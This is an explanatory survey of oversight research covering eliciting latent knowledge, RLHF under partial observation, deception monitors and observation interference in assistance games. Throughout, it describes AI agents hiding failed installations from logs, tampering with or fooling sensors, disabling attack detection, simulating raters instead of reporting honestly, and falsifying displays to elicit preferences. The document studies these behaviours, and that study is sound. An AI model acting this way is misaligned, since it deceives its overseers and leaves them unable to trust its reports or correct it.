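For any k below 0.7, A gets the most reward by copying and omitting the source. Above 0.7, it gets the most by copying and disclosing the source, and it might assemble the essay from fifty sources to have more to disclose. No value of k makes the original essay the best choice. Saunders notes in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that the problem arises when a good explanation lowers the overseer's evaluation. If an unacknowledged copy scored only 0.6, a small k would be harmless but unnecessary, because A would write the original essay without any reward for disclosing information.

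Using two models, a writer and an explainer, removes this conflict of interest. The writer produces the essay and is rewarded only with B's score. The explainer describes how the writer produced it and is rewarded only for Info. B reads the explanation before setting the score. With the numbers in the table, if the explainer names the source of every copy, the writer earns 0.7 for an original and 0.2 for a copy, so it writes originals.

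But the explainer has to know what the writer knew. If it sees only the essay, it faces the same trillion shelf numbers as B. If it also sees the writer's internal computation, it has to learn to interpret it, and B has to decide which interpretations to reward. B can check a claim that the essay came from a particular shelf, but has no way to check a claim that it came from no shelf at all.

*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* takes another approach. B specifies a set of forbidden actions and adjusts the reward so that A prefers any other action to one known to be forbidden. This stops A from handing in a known copy, but B still has to find out which actions to forbid.

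Taylor and colleagues made informed oversight one of the eight problems in their agenda. They distinguished it from the problem of scarce human feedback described in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, because an agent may deceive its overseer even when feedback is plentiful. They wanted methods that would still work for much more capable systems, with guarantees as strong as "the system makes zero significant mistakes" after some period.

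Following Christiano, Taylor and colleagues suggested that the agent submit a report with each action. For a novel, the report might list the works the book borrows from. That list would expose plagiarism but not a hidden message, and the designers cannot add a section for an offence they haven't thought of. They left open what kind of report would be general enough, and how to train an agent both to act well and to report on itself informatively.

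### Low marks for anything the overseer does not understand

In an online exchange with Christiano, a reader asked why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action whose rationale it doesn't understand. This would limit the agent to actions the overseer can understand, but the reader thought that was acceptable if developers could later build stronger overseers.

Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. In one of his examples, an AI recommends a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People who refuse all such advice permanently give up much of what the AI could do for them, and may lose out to others who accept it. By the time the overseer is strong enough to understand the argument, the agent may have moved on to harder ideas.

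The reader suggested that the overseer could approve an action after seeing that it had worked. Christiano answered that this brings back the original problem, because the agent may know why a result that looks good is not. In his example, an AI protects a computer system and gets a high reward when its owner sees no sign of an attack. The AI can earn that reward by disabling whatever would have revealed the attack.

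He also doubted that the rule has a clear meaning. Any real action has many consequences that the overseer understands and many that it doesn't, so actions can't be neatly classified by whether the overseer understands them. The owner of the bookkeeping firm may understand "pay this supplier" without knowing who controls the supplier's bank account.

The reader then proposed that the overseer judge each action as if it were the overseer's own idea, noting that people also approve bad ideas of their own. Christiano thought judging an agent's idea was different, because someone who works out a sophisticated plan usually understands why it works. The exceptions are plans found by luck or by a very powerful search, and training an agent is a powerful search.

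The reader also guessed that the agent has an advantage because it learns from all its past training, while the overseer starts fresh each time. If so, giving the overseer the same training data might help. Christiano agreed that this is a reason to think the problem may be solvable, but there is no guarantee that the overseer would learn everything from the data that the agent did.

### The diamond in the vault

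If the overseer can't work out what the agent knows, it might train the agent to report it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) call this problem ELK. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A *predictor* uses a camera's current view and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

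Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. For example, a thief might take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would show a diamond on its pedestal, so people would approve. But to forecast that video, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. The overseer could avoid such plans by asking it, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and getting an honest answer.

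More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them because a more capable AI might find plans that fool them all. They also consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it.

Their first proposal is to add a *reporter*, a part of the model that answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. People train it on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and anyone can see what happened. They hope that it will then answer honestly in hard cases. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in training:

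- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond among those points and answers "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack".
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and gives that answer.

When the person is right about every training case, the two reporters give identical answers. Their answers differ only when tampering fools the person, which is when the overseer most needs an honest answer. Similarly, Cohen's distal and proximal models of reward both fit ordinary experience, and only tampering distinguishes them.

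Labelling mistakes in the training data make the problem worse. If the person mislabels 5 of 1,000 videos, the direct translator's answers disagree with five labels and the human simulator's with none, so training favours the simulator. Even with perfect labels, Christiano and colleagues could not say which reporter training would produce. They still hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard.

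### A contest for honest reporters

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 entries and $274,000 in awards, and describes the main strategies with a counterexample to each.

The human simulator gives the same answers whenever the video is the same, whether or not the diamond is there, so one strategy is to reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a dishonest reporter can vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible.

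Another strategy was to reward the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with some task. The reporter could then pass information to the second AI through its choice of words or its answers to questions that people can't check, as in the cat-picture problem.

A third strategy penalised reporters whose answers changed abruptly when the predictor's internal state changed only slightly. Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera and plays a film of the untouched room on it. Raising the screen takes a second on the first attempt and half as long on each later one, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. A human simulator reports a theft nine times, then says that the diamond is safe, while a direct translator gives much the same answer on the ninth and tenth attempts. The strategy can fail if the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not"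 makes a small change to its internal state but a large change to what it believes, so an honest reporter would also change its answers abruptly.

The Alignment Research Center gave its larger prizes to proposals that survived every counterexample it had previously listed, and then described further counterexamples. Each counterexample is an imaginary predictor, so a method that fails on one might still work well on a real model. Christiano and colleagues adopted this strict standard because they wanted a method that would work however training had shaped the predictor.

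### What feedback on answers cannot guarantee

By 2026 nobody had found a method that meets that standard, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) had proved that one broad class of methods cannot. The paper calls an answer *honest* if the agent considers it the most probable one, and *truthful* if it is correct. It calls an agent *robustly capable* if it chooses the best policy under any change in its circumstances. For example, a robustly capable agent rewarded for reporting the actual weather will estimate the wind from its other instruments if it learns that its wind gauge has jammed at "no wind".

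One proof shows that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is truthful exactly when it is honest. Developers might therefore hope to train honesty by rewarding correct answers.

Two further results limit that hope. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent gives the answers it expects from the evaluator instead of its own. An owner would train this behaviour by always mistaking leased equipment for purchased equipment, but not by occasionally misreading a line at random.

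The second result covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose an engineer labels thousands of programs as correct or faulty and gets every label right. An agent that reports whether each program is correct and an agent that simulates the engineer would both score perfectly in training. Their answers would differ only later, on a program with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. If a training method might produce any agent with a perfect training score, it might produce the one that simulates the engineer.

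The proof rests mainly on the assumption that the training method favors neither agent, from which the conclusion follows almost immediately. Real training methods find some solutions more readily than others, but nobody has shown that this favors the honest one. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it does not show that dishonesty is likely. It also does not rule out methods that examine the agent's internal workings as well as its answers.

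Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. But a very advanced agent might have no concept that matches "the diamond" or "a leased machine", and then it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

### Looking for the answer inside the model

Current language models often contain knowledge that they don't express. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work on "quirky" models in which simple tests of a model's internal activity recovered the right answer even when its output was wrong. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. Examining the models' internals helped an auditor guess the fact, but the best methods that used only the models' text helped more.

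*Split Personality Training* proposes training the explainer as a second personality within the model it interprets, rather than as a separate model. This personality has direct access to what the model knows, which reduces the explainer's disadvantage in the essay example. Developers must still train it to be honest about cases they can't check.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling the model during training how good its evaluator is, across a range from weak to strong, and then asking it at deployment to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The aim is for the model to learn how answers should change as oversight improves and to extend that pattern to the ideal case. But the training examples stop at the strongest evaluator the developers have. A model could learn to satisfy that evaluator and no better one, and its training record would look the same as that of a model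 that had learned the intended pattern.

The Alignment Research Center moved towards a different way of using a model's internals. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the vault example and tries to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will stay from a prediction that it will only appear to stay. The method would flag a familiar prediction that arises in an unfamiliar way inside the model, so the overseer would not need an honest reporter. A researcher at the center described its theoretical progress in 2025 as the fastest since at least 2022, and a former colleague has written a series of posts on the obstacles that remain.

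Researchers can measure how well such methods work on models with planted secrets because they already know the secrets. An overseer who asks about a diamond that nobody can see has no known correct answer to check the model's answer against.

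## Human feedback based on partial observation

An overseer who cannot get a trustworthy answer about the diamond still has to judge the AI's work by what is visible. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when RLHF relies on such judgments. In one of its examples, ChatGPT with internet access in 2023 read web pages that its users did not see, and the users then gave its answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Lang and colleagues proved that training on such feedback can reward an agent for hiding its failures and for going to wasteful lengths to prove its successes.

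### Working out returns from comparisons

In a simple form of RLHF, a person sees two runs of an agent and picks the better one. Write s for a run, meaning the whole sequence of states the agent passes through. Its *return*, G(s), is the total reward of those states. People don't always pick the run with the higher return, so the standard model gives only a probability that they will:

P(s preferred to s′) = σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

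The number β measures how consistent the person is. With β = 1, a run that is one point better wins 73% of comparisons, and a run that is three points better wins 95%. Researchers call a person who chooses this way *Boltzmann-rational*.

The calculation also works backwards. If people prefer one run to another 73% of the time, the first must be one point better. With enough comparisons, a learner can find the difference in return between any two runs. It can't detect a constant added to every return, but such a constant doesn't change which policy is best. So when the person sees everything, the comparisons determine the optimal policy.

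### The return as it looks to the human

Now suppose the person sees only an observation of each state, and some states look the same. Let O(s) be everything the person observes during run s. From this they form a belief B, which gives the probability of each run that might have produced those observations. They then judge the run by the return they expect:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over every run s′.

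Two runs that look the same always have the same G_obs, however different they really are. Standard RLHF assumes that the person saw the true states, so when it infers the return from the person's choices, it recovers G_obs and treats it as G. The agent still sees the true state, and training leads it to maximise J_obs, the average of G_obs over the runs its policy produces, but the overseer wanted it to maximise J, the average true return. The same happens in direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains a model on comparisons without building a separate reward model.

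The person can err in either direction. Lang and colleagues define the *overestimation error* of a run as the amount by which it looks better than it is, and the *underestimation error* as the amount by which it looks worse:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

The policy that RLHF selects can show two failures relative to a reference policy, normally the truly best one. It shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and also looks better. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference but is truly worse.

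Overjustification can be harmful even though it leaves the human better informed. The paper's example is a PhD student who meets their advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour on what to do next. Spending the full hour on last week's work gives the advisor a more accurate picture but leaves no time for planning.

Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. An agent with no concept of a human observer can show deceptive inflation if its behaviour creates false impressions and training favours that behaviour for that reason.

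### Why one of the two faults must appear

Suppose that the state fully determines the observation. Suppose also that a policy π* is truly optimal but does not look best, while a policy π_obs looks best but is not optimal. By Theorem 4.5 of the paper, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

The proof is short. A run can't look both better and worse than it is, so G_obs(s) − G(s) always equals E⁺(s) − E⁻(s). Averaging over the runs of a policy π gives

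J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π),

where the bars mark averages. Since π_obs looks better than π* but is worse, the left side is larger for π_obs. The right side must be larger too, so π_obs has either a higher overestimation error or a lower underestimation error. Together with the fact that π_obs looks better, a higher overestimation error is deceptive inflation. Together with the fact that it is worse, a lower underestimation error is overjustification.

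*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality. If a policy's evaluation error is J_obs − J, then the error of π_obs must exceed that of π* by at least the true return that π_obs loses relative to π*. For example, if π_obs earns three points less true return than π*, the human must overrate π_obs by at least three points more than π*.

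The theorem is nearly true by definition. It doesn't show how often the policy that looks best is a bad one, or how much value the overseer loses. Its assumptions also favor RLHF, because they include unlimited comparisons from a person who calculates expected returns. What the person sees depends only on the state of the world, so the model leaves out anything the agent tells them. This excludes an example that Lang and colleagues give, in which an AI manages someone's savings and falsely assures them that the savings are growing.

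### Hiding a failed installation

Their main example is an agent that installs software on a user's computer. It first installs graphics card drivers, which earns 1 point, and then decides what to do about CUDA, a package that lets programs run calculations on the card. Installing CUDA earns 10 points, and a failed attempt loses 5. The human sees only a log of messages.

The agent can also install CUDA with an extra instruction that discards error messages. A successful installation still appears in the log, but a failed one does not. A hidden failure is worth −5 − r, where r is how much more the human dislikes a failure when the agent conceals it.

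If the log reports the drivers and contains nothing about CUDA, the human can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. Let p_H be the probability they give to a hidden failure. The run then looks as if it is worth

(1 − p_H) · 1 + p_H · (1 − 5 − r) = 1 − p_H(5 + r).

If the agent hid a failure, the true return is −4 − r, so the human overestimates it by (1 − p_H)(5 + r). The overestimate is the same if the agent skips the drivers, fails to install CUDA and leaves the log empty. The table shows the possible runs after the drivers are installed, for r = 1 and p_H = 0.1.

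| What happens with CUDA | True return | Return as it looks | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stops without trying | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 too low |
| The installation succeeds | 11 | 11 | none |
| It fails and the log shows the error | −4 | −4 | none |
| It fails and the agent hides the error | −5 | 0.4 | 5.4 too high |

Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time. An agent that uses ordinary logging earns 3.5 points on average and appears to earn 3.5. An agent that discards errors earns 3.0 on average but appears to earn 5.7, so RLHF selects it. The second agent's behavior is deceptive inflation because its average overestimation error is 2.7, compared with zero for the first agent.

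Hiding errors looks better whenever a hidden failure looks better than a visible one, which happens if

p_H < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1, the agent would learn to log its errors only if the human were more than 83% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure. A stronger dislike of concealment helps only if the human also suspects concealment. If p_H stays at 0.1, r has to exceed 45, which would make a hidden failure about ten times as bad as a visible one.

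Lang and colleagues trained agents on the choices of a simulated human. They varied r and p_H, and the agents switched from hiding errors to logging them at exactly the values the formula predicts. This confirms the mathematics but does not show how real people read logs, though language models have misled human raters in similar ways in other experiments.

### The suspicious human

Suspicion does not always solve the problem. Suppose that CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten. The agent should now stop after the drivers, because stopping is worth 1 and trying is worth −2.5 on average. But if p_H is 0.9, the human values stopping at −4.4, because they take the missing message as a sign of a hidden failure. RLHF then selects an agent that attempts the installation with full logging. The attempt usually fails, but the human can see that the agent hid nothing.

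Making the human less suspicious just leads the agent to hide errors again. If the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, no value of p_H makes stopping look best, because an agent that tries with errors hidden leaves the same log as one that stopped if it fails, and a better log if it succeeds.

The paper's other main example concerns how much the agent should report. The agent installs Python and then, if it chooses, NumPy, a library for numerical work. Installing NumPy earns 5 points, and a visible failure loses 1. By default the log shows only errors, so a successful installation doesn't appear in it. The agent can switch on verbose logging, which proves that the installation worked but fills the log with text the human doesn't want to read. Using verbose logging subtracts r points.

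Here the human has to interpret a lack of output. Let p_D be the probability they give to the agent having succeeded without logging it, as opposed to not having tried. Stopping after Python then appears to add 5p_D points. If the installation succeeds half the time and r = 1, verbose logging adds 1.5 points on average, and the human sees exactly what happened. Stopping therefore looks better to the human whenever p_D is above 0.3.

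A trusting human therefore gets an agent that doesn't install NumPy and lets them assume it is there. With p_D at 0.9, doing nothing appears to be worth 4.5 points. If the human is suspicious, with p_D at 0.1, the agent overjustifies, cluttering the log to prove that it did the work. The best policy is to install NumPy quietly, which is worth 2 points on average. RLHF never selects it, because a quiet installation at best looks the same in the log as doing nothing, and it may leave an error message.

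A further example shows that the problem doesn't come from how the human chooses, because no pattern of choices between what the human can see makes honest work the agent's best option. Suppose honest bookkeeping usually produces a tidy balance sheet but sometimes leaves a visible mess, while faking the books always produces an identical tidy sheet. If the owner's choices favour tidy sheets, the agent does best by faking, because that never leaves a mess. If they favour messes, the agent does best by making one every time. If they favour neither, the agent has no reason to prefer honest work.

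Training can also lead an agent to influence what the human believes about events the agent did not cause. In another of the paper's examples, an agent sometimes starts a run in a bad situation by chance. It then gives up reward to make the run look as if it started better. When the start is lucky, it may instead give up reward to make sure the human notices. A bookkeeping agent that inherits a bad debt could have the same incentive to disguise it.

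An overestimate alone does not prove that a policy is bad. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the best action looks better than it is. They also construct cases in which a poor action looks worse than it is but is still chosen, because the best action looks like something terrible.

### A human who knows the policy

If the human knows the agent's exact policy, understands how the world works and updates their beliefs perfectly, then J_obs equals J for every policy, so there is no gap between appearance and reality.

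The reason is that a human who updates perfectly makes overestimates and underestimates that cancel out. Suppose the human knows that the agent stops after the drivers half the time and otherwise tries to install CUDA with errors hidden, and that half of those installations succeed. A log with nothing about CUDA then appears in 75% of runs, and a third of those contain a hidden failure. With r = 1, the human values every such log at −1. This is 2 points too low for the half of all runs in which the agent stopped, and 4 points too high for the quarter with a hidden failure. Each error shifts the average by 1 point, in opposite directions, so the human's estimate of the policy's average value is correct.

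Lang and colleagues point out that such a person could work out how good the policy is without observing anything. Real raters don't know the policy, and training keeps changing it. A rater who was appropriately suspicious in the first week of training may be too trusting by the fourth, because the agent has learned how the rater responds to a missing message.

### Correcting for what the human believes

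If developers knew how the human interprets each log, they could in principle account for that interpretation. For example, a learner given the information that the human interprets a silent log as success 90% of the time could attribute the human's approval to the success they imagined rather than to what the agent did. How much could the learner then infer about the true return?

Theorem 5.2 of the paper answers this. Even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the human's belief, the learner can identify the true return G only up to

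G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ is any change to the returns that meets two conditions. For every possible observation, G′ must average to zero under the human's belief. It must also be possible to produce G′ by assigning a reward to each state. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such changes the *ambiguity*. In their notation it is ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, where **B** turns returns into what the human expects and **Γ** turns rewards into returns. If the only change that qualifies is zero, the comparisons settle the return up to a constant, as they do when the human sees everything.

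In the CUDA example, the human's choices still don't determine the reward values. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent discarded error messages, and both outcomes are worth 10. Suppose the human considers the two equally likely. They would make the same choices if success with errors discarded were worth 30 and ordinary success were worth −10, because the average is still 10. A learner that inferred those values would train the agent to discard errors every time, and more comparisons would not correct the error.

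In the NumPy example the ambiguity disappears. The human confuses only two runs, stopping after Python and installing NumPy quietly, and the learner can find the value of stopping from runs that the human sees clearly. If the agent tries to install NumPy without Python, it fails visibly, and comparing that run with doing nothing shows that a failure lowers the reward by 1 point. A visible failure after Python is also unambiguous, so stopping after Python must be worth 1 point more than that failure. If the human values a silent log at 4.5 points more than stopping, and p_D is 0.9, a quiet success must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 points more than stopping.

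Random noise doesn't necessarily create ambiguity either. In one example, two options are worth −1 and 2, and the human sees the correct label two times in three. They expect a value of 0 when they see the first label and 1 when they see the second. A learner that knows the error rate can recover the true values from these expectations by solving two equations. This agrees with the work on corrupted rewards, where random errors did much less damage than errors that always occurred in the same place.

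Where ambiguity remains, modelling the human's belief can do more harm than ignoring it. Suppose options A and B look the same and are both worth 1, while C looks different and is worth 2. Ordinary RLHF correctly chooses C. A learner that allows for the human's uncertainty might conclude that A is worth 5 and B is worth −3, because these values average 1 and so fit the same choices if the human thinks A and B equally likely. It would then choose A. Lang and colleagues leave open how a learner should choose among returns that fit equally well, or how cautiously it should act when it can't choose among them.

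### How accurate does the model have to be?

Developers will never know a person's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred return. Their bound on the return error is proportional to the belief error, and it also depends on how much the human's expectations change when the true returns change.

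The NumPy example shows that the correction is least reliable when the human has hardly considered what actually happened. If the true p_D is 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.88, it values a quiet success at 5.1 points when the correct figure is 5. If the true p_D is 0.02 and the learner assumes 0.04, the error in p_D is the same size, but the result is half the correct figure. The human values silence at only 0.1 points, so the learner calculates 0.1 / 0.04 = 2.5. An agent trained on that figure would go back to verbose logging, because a quiet installation now seems to be worth 0.75 points on average and a verbose one is worth 1.5.

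The paper tests the correction in four versions of the two examples, all with r = 1. Each learner received a simulated human's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of runs, and the corrected learner also received the human's exact beliefs.

| Task and chance of success | Human's belief | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that models the belief | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | A missing message means a hidden failure: 50% | Hides errors | Hides errors | Installs with ordinary logging |
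| CUDA, 10% | A missing message means a hidden failure: 90% | Installs with ordinary logging | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy, 50% | Silence means success: 90% | Skips NumPy | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | Silence means success: 10% | Installs with verbose logging | Installs quietly | Installs quietly |

Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four cases, and modelling the human's belief corrected three of them. The correction failed in the first CUDA case because of the ambiguity. The second CUDA case has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its correct result to luck. The theory guarantees the other two successes, but only for a learner that knows exactly what the human believes.

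### What do evaluators believe?

In these examples the human chooses between two explanations of a short log. A real log may have thousands of lines, and nobody assigns a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a simpler description, which assumes that people think in terms of *features*, such as whether a robot has grasped a ball, and judge a run by adding up the value of the features they believe it has.

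In early research on RLHF, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought a simulated robot hand was holding a ball when it was only between the ball and the camera, and they rewarded it for that. A learner that knew what the evaluators believed could infer that they approved of grasping.

Ambiguity can remain with features too. Suppose the bookkeeping firm's owner values both a balance sheet that balances and entries backed by receipts. If the owner assumes that every balanced sheet also has its receipts, the learner can infer from their ratings only what the two are worth together. An agent can produce one without the other, and the ratings don't show how much that would matter to the owner. The problem goes away if the owner's beliefs about different sheets vary enough to separate the features. Lang and Forré call a belief model with this property *complete*.

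Developers don't have a list of the features people use. Lang and Forré prove that developers don't need one if they have a complete model flexible enough to represent every set of values and judgments that the true model allows. They suggest building this flexible model from the internal representations of a large AI model, in the hope that human concepts correspond to simple combinations of the AI model's own concepts. The proposal is preliminary, and they have not tested it.

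Beliefs can also change while people are giving feedback. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, studied what raters think an agent can do. A short road along a cliff is the better route for a perfect driver, but a rater who prefers it may train an imperfect driver to drive off the cliff. In a simulated grid with cliffs, an agent that never moved at random earned 7.92 on average when the simulated rater knew this, and between 1.71 and 3.49 when the rater expected random moves. Accurate beliefs gave the best result at three of the four rates of random movement. The exception was an agent that moved at random 10% of the time, which did better with a rater who assumed it never did.

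Dandekar and colleagues then showed people a video of a self-driving car before asking them to compare pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. Some saw the car drive well, and others saw it drift across lanes and crash. Those who saw the crash chose the more cautious clips more often (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis used 46 people in each group, out of 259 who took part, and counted only answers given with extreme confidence.

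The study concerned competence rather than concealment, but it suggests that a rater's suspicion can change, so developers can't measure it once and build that number into training. Dandekar and colleagues recommend regularly showing raters what the current version of the agent does. This would be a partial remedy, because it would bring raters a little closer to the ideal human who knows the policy. The demonstrations have to be representative, since whoever picks them can mislead the raters. An agent's hidden actions are the hardest to demonstrate because the developers may not know about them either.

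A user may see everything an assistant does and still misjudge how its advice will turn out when they act on it. *RLHS* (2025) addresses this problem and distinguishes it from the one studied by Lang and colleagues, whose model covers only the interaction the human is judging.

### Letting a monitor see the whole run

The other approach is to reduce what the evaluator can't see. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few resource-intensive evaluations based on full information with many less intensive ones based on partial information. They also suggest letting the human ask the agent what happened. Asking the agent leads back to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, where Friedl and colleagues proved that a capable agent will learn to repeat an evaluator's predictable mistakes.

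Li and colleagues argue that models of human belief which someone has to write by hand won't work for agents that converse freely and use many tools. They train a second AI, a *monitor*, to read the agent's complete record and describe any deception it finds. A fixed *verifier*, also a language model, checks the accusation against the record. If the accusation holds up, the monitor earns a reward and the agent pays a penalty. The agent therefore maximises

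observed reward − λ × the verifier's score,

where λ sets the size of the penalty. If the verifier is perfect, and the average penalty for each deceptive policy exceeds what that policy gains from the evaluator's errors, the agent's best choice is to be honest. In the first CUDA example, where discarding errors makes the agent's work look 2.7 points better than it is, an average penalty above 2.7 would meet this condition.

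Agents trained with this method, built on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, deceived less than agents trained with other methods in tests on role-playing, question answering with a search engine, and online shopping. The method reduced deception in role-playing by 26.0% more than the best alternative. It raised success without deception by 15.3% on the search task and by up to 39.8% on the shopping task. The gains persisted when the monitor was noticeably less capable than the agent.

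An imperfect verifier can also be enough if its average score for any accusation is always off by less than half the reward for a correct accusation, and the penalties remain large enough. This has to hold for every run, including runs where the deception is too subtle for the verifier to recognise. The CUDA agent is easy to catch because the command that discards errors appears in the record, but a false ledger entry that looks honest is much harder to catch, even with a complete record.

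## Why an assistant that shares the human's goal might still hide things

A monitor that penalises agents for hiding information may also penalise an agent that was trying to help. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study an assistant with exactly the same goal as the human. They prove that such an assistant must sometimes hide things to get the best result for both, even though it gains nothing from undeserved approval.

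### One goal, two views of the world

In an *assistance game*, a human and an AI assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it, so the assistant has to work this out from what the human does. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* that the assistant never sees the rewards, even at the end, and therefore has no reward signal to inflate.

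In the *partially observable* version, each side also sees only part of the world. At each step the human takes an action a_H, the assistant takes an action a_A, and both earn

R(s, a_H, a_A; θ),

where s is the state of the world and θ stands for the human's preferences. Each then receives a separate observation. An action can change the world, what the other side observes, or both. The two policies that together earn the highest expected total reward form an *optimal policy pair*.

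In a variant of the CUDA example, the assistant shares the human's goal. Logging is off at first, and the assistant's attempt to install CUDA succeeds half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 point if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment loses half a point on average, so the human is better off skipping it and earning nothing. If the assistant turns logging on first, the human runs the experiment only after a success, and both earn 0.5 points on average. The optimal assistant therefore reveals its failures, while RLHF can produce deceptive inflation by rewarding an agent for hiding them.

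An action *interferes* with the human's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would have given the human more information. One observation is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing the state of the world, but not the reverse. For example, a full ledger is more informative than a copy with one column blacked out, because anyone with the ledger can make the copy, but nobody can recover the column from the copy.

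This definition is broad. An assistant that knows a door is locked could show the human this by trying the handle, so not trying it can count as interference. Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still assign accurate probabilities to what is going on. Interference makes that human less certain but not mistaken, while a human who doesn't know the policy could be misled.

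### Free information and a shortened list

A person deciding alone never does worse, on average, by looking at free evidence first. I. J. Good published a proof in 1967, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces earlier versions of the argument to Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage. Let f(j, k) be the expected value of choosing option j when the evidence turns out to be k, multiplied by the probability of k. Then

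Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

A person who sees the evidence and then picks the best option can expect to do at least as well as if they had picked one in advance, because they can still ignore the evidence.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists one of the theorem's conditions, which is that the choice doesn't alter the odds of the states. Information can also be harmful when there are other players. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a player who moves second and is worse off for having seen the first player's move. But those players have different interests, so one might still expect the theorem to hold for a human and an assistant who want the same thing.

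An assistant that shares the human's goal can still have reason to hide information if we look at its actions one at a time. Suppose the human asks for a list of the CUDA versions available to install. Of ten versions, only some are available, and only some of those work with the other software on the computer. Only the assistant knows which ones are compatible. It can remove any versions from the list but can't send a message. The human then picks one version and earns 1 point if it is both available and compatible.

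The assistant's best policy is to remove every incompatible version. Whatever the human picks from the shortened list will then work, so they always earn the point. With the full list, they would have to guess, and would succeed only about 53% of the time under the probabilities in the paper's formal version of the game. Every optimal policy pair in this game involves interference, even though the human also plays optimally.

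Emmons and colleagues reconcile this with Good's theorem by comparing whole policies instead of single actions. A human who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions can infer from the shortened list that the remaining versions are compatible, which the full list would not have shown. But they no longer know which incompatible versions are available, so neither policy gives them strictly less information than the other. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference in this wider sense. As in Good's theorem, if another policy with the same effects gave the human strictly more information, they could ignore the extra information and act as before.

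The human can choose well from the filtered list without knowing that it was filtered, but they will then wrongly believe that the missing versions are unavailable.

The assistant hides versions only because it has private knowledge and no better way to pass it on. If it has no private knowledge, some optimal pair avoids interfering actions. The same is true if it can send the human unlimited messages, since it could then leave the list alone and say which versions work. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people may not understand them.

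### A false choice that reveals a preference

The assistant may also interfere to learn what the human wants. In the paper's example, a human picks one of two machines for a computing job. Sometimes the choice is between a machine built around graphics processors (GPUs) and one built around ordinary processors (CPUs). At other times both are CPU machines, one with an Intel chip and one with an AMD chip. The human cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about Intel versus AMD, but the assistant knows neither preference. Later, the assistant must choose between a GPU and a CPU machine for the human. Getting the machine the human prefers is worth 1 point now and 10 points later.

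When both machines have CPUs, the assistant learns nothing about the more important preference by displaying them accurately. If the assistant makes one look like a GPU machine, the human's choice reveals that preference. Suppose the human is equally likely to hold either view on each question. The accurate display then earns 1 + 5 = 6 points on average, because the assistant has to guess later, while the false display earns 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

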